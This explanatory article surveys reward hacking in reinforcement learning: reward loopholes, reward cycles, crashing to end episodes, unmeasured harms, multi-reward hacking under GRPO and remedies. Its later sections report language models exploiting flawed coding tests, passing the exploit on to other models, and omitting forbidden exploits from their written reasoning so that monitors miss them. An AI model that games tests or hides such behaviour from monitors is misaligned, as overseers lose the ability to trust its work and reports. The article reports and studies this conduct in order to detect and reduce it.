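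written return of A < written return of B, but true return of A > true return of B

An agent that moves from A to B raises its score and does the real job worse.

Suppose a robot should clean three rooms that matter equally. If its reward covers only the attic, it scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the second choice cleans more of the house. If the reward covers both the attic and the bedroom, the robot can never score higher by cleaning fewer rooms.

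Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can randomise freely, two rewards avoid this problem only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same score. The theorem is for a single agent, but it applies to each team member while the others' policies stay fixed. Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking, so it adds no loopholes to those already in the task reward. Other shaping terms lack this protection, and bonuses of this kind led Devlin and Kudenko's agents to settle on the −10 state.

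This is a strict standard, because it counts loopholes that agents may never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only if a policy trained on the written reward does worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving.

### Reward cycles

Suppose a designer wants two agents to keep apart, and gives each of them 1 point for every metre the gap between them grows, with no penalty when it shrinks. Agents that start 2 metres apart can move to 5 metres and earn 3 points each, then come back together and part again for another 3. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, repeating this forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8 points, which is more than a single reward of 10 for finishing the task. To keep earning these points, the agents have to approach each other repeatedly, which the designer wanted to discourage.

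Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, describe an early case of an agent exploiting a shaped reward. The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first it earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

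Reward cycles have also appeared when several agents learn together, as in the back-and-forth movement in the early ARMS runs. But the reward in those runs was a learned measure of progress, so it is only an inference that a safety term would produce the same behaviour.

The remedy is to subtract as much reward for each metre the gap shrinks as the agents earn for each metre it grows. This is potential-based shaping with the gap as the potential. Without discounting, a round trip earns 3 − 3 = 0. With discounting, the earlier proof applies only if the shaping term includes the factor γ.

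Potential-based shaping cannot change the best policy. A designer who wants to change it can instead penalise closeness itself, for example by subtracting 1 point at every step when the gap is under 5 metres. Moving apart then stops the penalty but adds no reward, so an agent gains nothing by coming back.

### Early endings

An agent that loses reward at every step has a reason to end the episode, and crashing may be the quickest way. Suppose each step costs 1 point, a crash costs 10 and ends the episode, and reaching a goal 20 steps away earns 5:

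crash on the first step: −1 − 10 = −11

reach the goal: −20 + 5 = −15

The agent does better by crashing, even though the designer penalised crashes and rewarded the goal.

These totals ignore discounting, which can reverse the result. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal scores about −8.1 and crashing still scores −11, so the agent prefers the goal. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal scores about −14.1, so crashing is better again. A higher discount factor gives more weight to distant harm, but here it also gives more weight to the later steps that a crash would avoid.

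Melcer and colleagues' grid-world agents at first learned to crash immediately, so this happens with several learners too. Having several agents may also create an incentive that a single agent wouldn't have. If one agent's crash ends the episode for everyone, a partner that had nothing to do with it scores −1 instead of −15, so the partner might learn to cause a crash by blocking the other's path. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a published finding.

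The designer can close the loophole by raising the crash penalty. In the example, a penalty above 14 is enough, but if the goal were 50 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 44, and large penalties can teach agents to do nothing. The designer could instead keep subtracting the step cost after a crash until the time limit. With a limit of 20 steps, crashing at once would then score −30. Another option is to drop the step cost and rely on discounting to encourage speed, since a reward of 5 is worth less the later it arrives. Crashing then scores −10, and reaching the goal always scores above zero.

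The evidence for these fixes is mostly arithmetic that designers can do before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* gives eight simple checks for reward functions and reports flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards it examines.

### Harm that nobody measures

A reward may also leave out something that matters. The best-known traffic example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), in which cars join a motorway from a slip road. The aim was a short average journey, but the agent was rewarded for a high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to keep the motorway traffic flowing freely by stopping the joining cars on the slip road.

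Blocking a car from joining can raise the average speed if the motorway is busy enough. Suppose motorway cars travel at 30 metres per second if nobody joins, and everyone travels at 28 if one car merges. With 20 cars on the motorway, blocking the new car gives an average of 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6, counting the blocked car as stationary. That beats 28. With only 10 cars, blocking gives about 27.3, so merging is better. Blocking gives the higher average only when there are more than 14 cars on the motorway, so a test in light traffic would miss the problem. The average speed can be high even though one car never moves, much as a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still cause rare disasters.

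Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four simulations, including a pandemic and the control of a patient's blood sugar. Five of the rewards worsened true performance. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed suddenly as the network grew, and the true reward fell sharply while the written one rose. The two rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked only the correlation would have had little warning. A safety term that worked with small networks may therefore fail with larger ones.

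The traffic case had only one learner, a policy that controlled the automated cars, while a fixed model of human driving controlled the rest. Pan and colleagues also cite a case with several learners, from a 2020 study of hide-and-seek with three to six agents. With no penalty for leaving the play area, the hiding agents learned to run away from the seekers endlessly.

A penalty for leaving would address that exploit, but only after somebody noticed it. Measuring a harm in too small an area causes a similar problem. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. A designer who counts crashes only inside the junction could end up with cars that crash just before it.

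### Repairing a reward after the exploit appears

Such exploits still often surprise researchers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, 16 of them newly documented, including agents that exploited their rewards. A collection of striking cases shows that the problem persists but not how often it occurs.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a way to correct a flawed reward without starting again:

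1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs from this policy and from a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written controller.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
4. Learn a correction to add to the reward, and repeat.

When the written reward ranks two runs differently from the person, the method favours lowering the reward for the rejected run over raising it for the preferred one, on the reasoning that most known exploits come from rewards that are too generous somewhere. When the rankings agree, the method aims to leave the reward unchanged. In the motorway case, a person would presumably reject runs in which a car never leaves the slip road, and the correction would lower the reward for stopping there.

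On benchmarks that Pan and colleagues introduced, the method consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the simulated judge could take into account every relevant harm, including some that a person watching a recording might miss. Comparing whole runs also doesn't show which of several agents was at fault.

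Another approach is to screen experience before the agent learns from it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) predict how training would go with and without each new piece of experience. They score both predictions using the agent's existing estimate of what is valuable, and discard the experience if including it would lower the score. An agent that found a loophole would therefore not learn from it if the result looked bad by that earlier estimate. This reduced reward hacking in four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks while the agents kept improving at the intended task. The method is harder to apply with several learners, because each agent's earlier estimate would depend on how the others used to behave.

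Designers can also monitor agents for signs of reward hacking. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six detectors and checked them against 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. About 78% of the episodes the detectors flagged were real cases, and the detectors found about 82% of all real cases. The paper's remedies reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled tests. However, one of the main detectors compares the written reward with the true objective, which requires someone to measure the true objective, and a designer who can do that might be better off putting it in the reward.

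### Harm moved onto other agents

An agent can lower its own penalty by making other agents worse off. Suppose three cars are driving in a line, and each loses points only for its own crashes and near misses. The front car can brake hard to avoid a near miss and its 2-point penalty. The car behind brakes in time, but the third car hits it, and those two lose 7 points each. Braking hard leaves the front car 2 points better off but lowers the three cars' combined score by 12.

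Direct evidence is lacking that agents learn to escape a safety penalty by pushing it onto each other, although recent work comes close. Cao and colleagues observe that methods for shared limits usually limit the total cost without determining which agents should absorb it, and that when one agent updates its policy, it changes which policies keep the others within the limit. For example, if two robots share a limit of 10 collisions and one settles on a route that causes 8, the other has only 2 left. Their experiments show that dividing the penalty better can help a team, but not that agents learn to shift it onto each other.

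Giving every agent the full penalty for every crash would remove the front car's incentive, but it would also produce the noisy signal described earlier. SafeDiSTL's division by influence would probably not help here, because Zheng and colleagues keep the other recorded actions fixed when they measure the influence of one. The front car affects the crash behind it only through the second driver's decision to brake. The calculation keeps that decision fixed, so the front car would lose little or nothing.

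A difference reward could do better if the simulator let the other drivers react. When the scene was rerun without the hard braking, the crash behind would not happen. The designer would need a good model of how the other drivers react, which is hard to get while they are still learning.

### Loopholes created by adding rewards together

A reward may be exploitable even if each of its terms is sensible. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for delivering a package and 1 point for avoiding collisions. A robot that stands still always earns the point for avoiding collisions. An inexperienced robot that attempts the delivery might succeed 60% of the time and avoid collisions 30% of the time, for an average of 0.9 points. Standing still earns more, so the robot may stop attempting deliveries before it becomes good at them.

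Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse this problem in language models that train on several rewards at once. Their model has a main reward that is hard to earn and a secondary one that is easy. One behaviour always earns the secondary reward, while another aims for the main reward but sometimes fails. If each reward is worth 1 point, the easy behaviour scores higher on average by

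(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

where η is the chance that one response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that an attempt at the main reward succeeds when it doesn't earn both. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the difference is only 0.09. Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that an idealised version of GRPO, a common training method for language models, ends up choosing the easy behaviour every time. This happens even if the model starts out favouring the harder one.

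In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to solve maths problems and added a reward for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness only** | 63.4% | 310 |
| **Correctness and brevity, equal weights** | 22.0% | 9 |
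| **Correctness 90%, brevity 10%** | 21.3% | 9 |
| **Lagrangian method** | 22.2% | 9 |
| **Brevity counts only if correct** | 58.1% | 175 |

With equal weights, the model learned to give a bare guess. Short correct solutions existed, but guessing earned the brevity reward more reliably.

Reducing the secondary weight to 10% didn't help here because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, but two are short. The short answers get a training signal of about 1.73 whether brevity is worth 0.5 or 0.1, because the division cancels the weight. In another test, with a reward for negative answers, a 10% weight protected Qwen3-4B, but on a smaller model every weight tried between 0.1 and 0.5 eventually led to failure.

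The remedy in the last row makes the secondary reward conditional on the main one:

reward = main × (1 + secondary)/2

where each reward is 0 or 1. A short wrong answer now scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. Li and colleagues prove that in their model, this leads training to the harder behaviour whenever it has some chance of success.

Applying this to safety requires choosing which reward is the main one. If delivery is the main reward, a robot that delivers its package after a collision scores 0.5, while one that stays safe but delivers nothing scores 0. If safety is the main reward, every collision scores 0, but standing still scores 0.5. A robot that can deliver safely only 30% of the time, and collides otherwise, would then do better by standing still. To choose the main reward, Li and colleagues train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes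 the model's behaviour least. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a match with the true aim.

All their tests used single language models, so we can only infer that the same thing happens in teams. In the E2C tests, agents stayed still to avoid collisions, which is a similar outcome, but the cause may have been too little exploration.

### When an exploit spreads between agents

An exploit can spread to agents that never trained on the flawed reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that write programs. The experiment shows how reward hacking can spread, but it provides no direct evidence about shaping for safety because the flaw was in a test score, not a safety term.

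Hu and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 1,461 difficult programming problems. The models earned reward when an automated test reported a pass, but the test had known weaknesses. A stricter test, not used for the reward, checked whether the code worked. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the weaknesses. In another, the models first trained on synthetic documents about the testing environment, and the instructions didn't mention reward hacking. All four models learned to exploit the test in both versions.

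Hu and colleagues then gave passing programs from two of the models in the second version to fourteen other models as examples, and asked those models to solve different problems. The table shows how often some of the fourteen copied the exploit after seeing ten examples from one of the two source models, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. The last column covers only runs in which the model's first attempt failed the test and it could try again with feedback.

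| Target model | First attempt | After failure and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.4% | 24.9% |

Six of the open-weight targets had exploit rates below 1% on the first attempt, perhaps because some of them could not recognise or reproduce the exploit. Capability alone doesn't explain the differences, though, because GPT-5.5 was capable enough but rarely used the exploit at first. It did so more often after feedback, although the rate varied a lot between runs. This shows that testing only first attempts can miss the problem.

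The exploit also spread when the models shared no code. When a source model wrote only a plan in ordinary language, other models sometimes carried out the exploit, whereas plans from a clean model led to almost no exploits.

Whether an exploit keeps spreading depends on how many honest solutions compete with it. Suppose each model learns from k passing programs by earlier models. While exploits are still rare, their share is multiplied at each stage by roughly

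R = kθ/u

where θ is the chance that a model copies an exploit when exactly one of its examples contains it, and u is the chance that the model solves the problem honestly without such examples. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 1.25 on hard problems where u is 0.4, so the exploit spreads. On easier problems where u is 0.8, R is about 0.63 and the exploit dies out.

While training the original models, Hu and colleagues tried telling them not to exploit the test. This delayed the behaviour and reduced it somewhat, but did not prevent it. It also made some models less open about their exploits. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B left exploits out of its written reasoning in under 1% of confirmed cases when the instructions asked for them, but in 97% when the instructions forbade them, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed most of the forbidden exploits.

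Code review worked better. Asking models to check their own code reduced exploits for every model tested, though most still produced some. A separate reviewing model blocked most exploits, and several reviewers let through almost none when the programmers received their rejections as feedback. However, the strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers were easier to fool when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test. These trials covered only exploits that spread from a planner to a programmer.

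Hu and colleagues also recommend checking the final result with a test that doesn't share the original's weaknesses. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides some evidence for fixing the test environment. Simple fixes reduced the rate of exploits by language-model agents by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed as many tasks. But some models that never exploited the standard tasks did exploit harder versions.

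Teams of reinforcement learners often share one policy network, so an exploit can spread without imitation. For example, if one car in a team finds a position where a faulty sensor misses collisions, training on the reward it earns there changes the network that controls all the cars.
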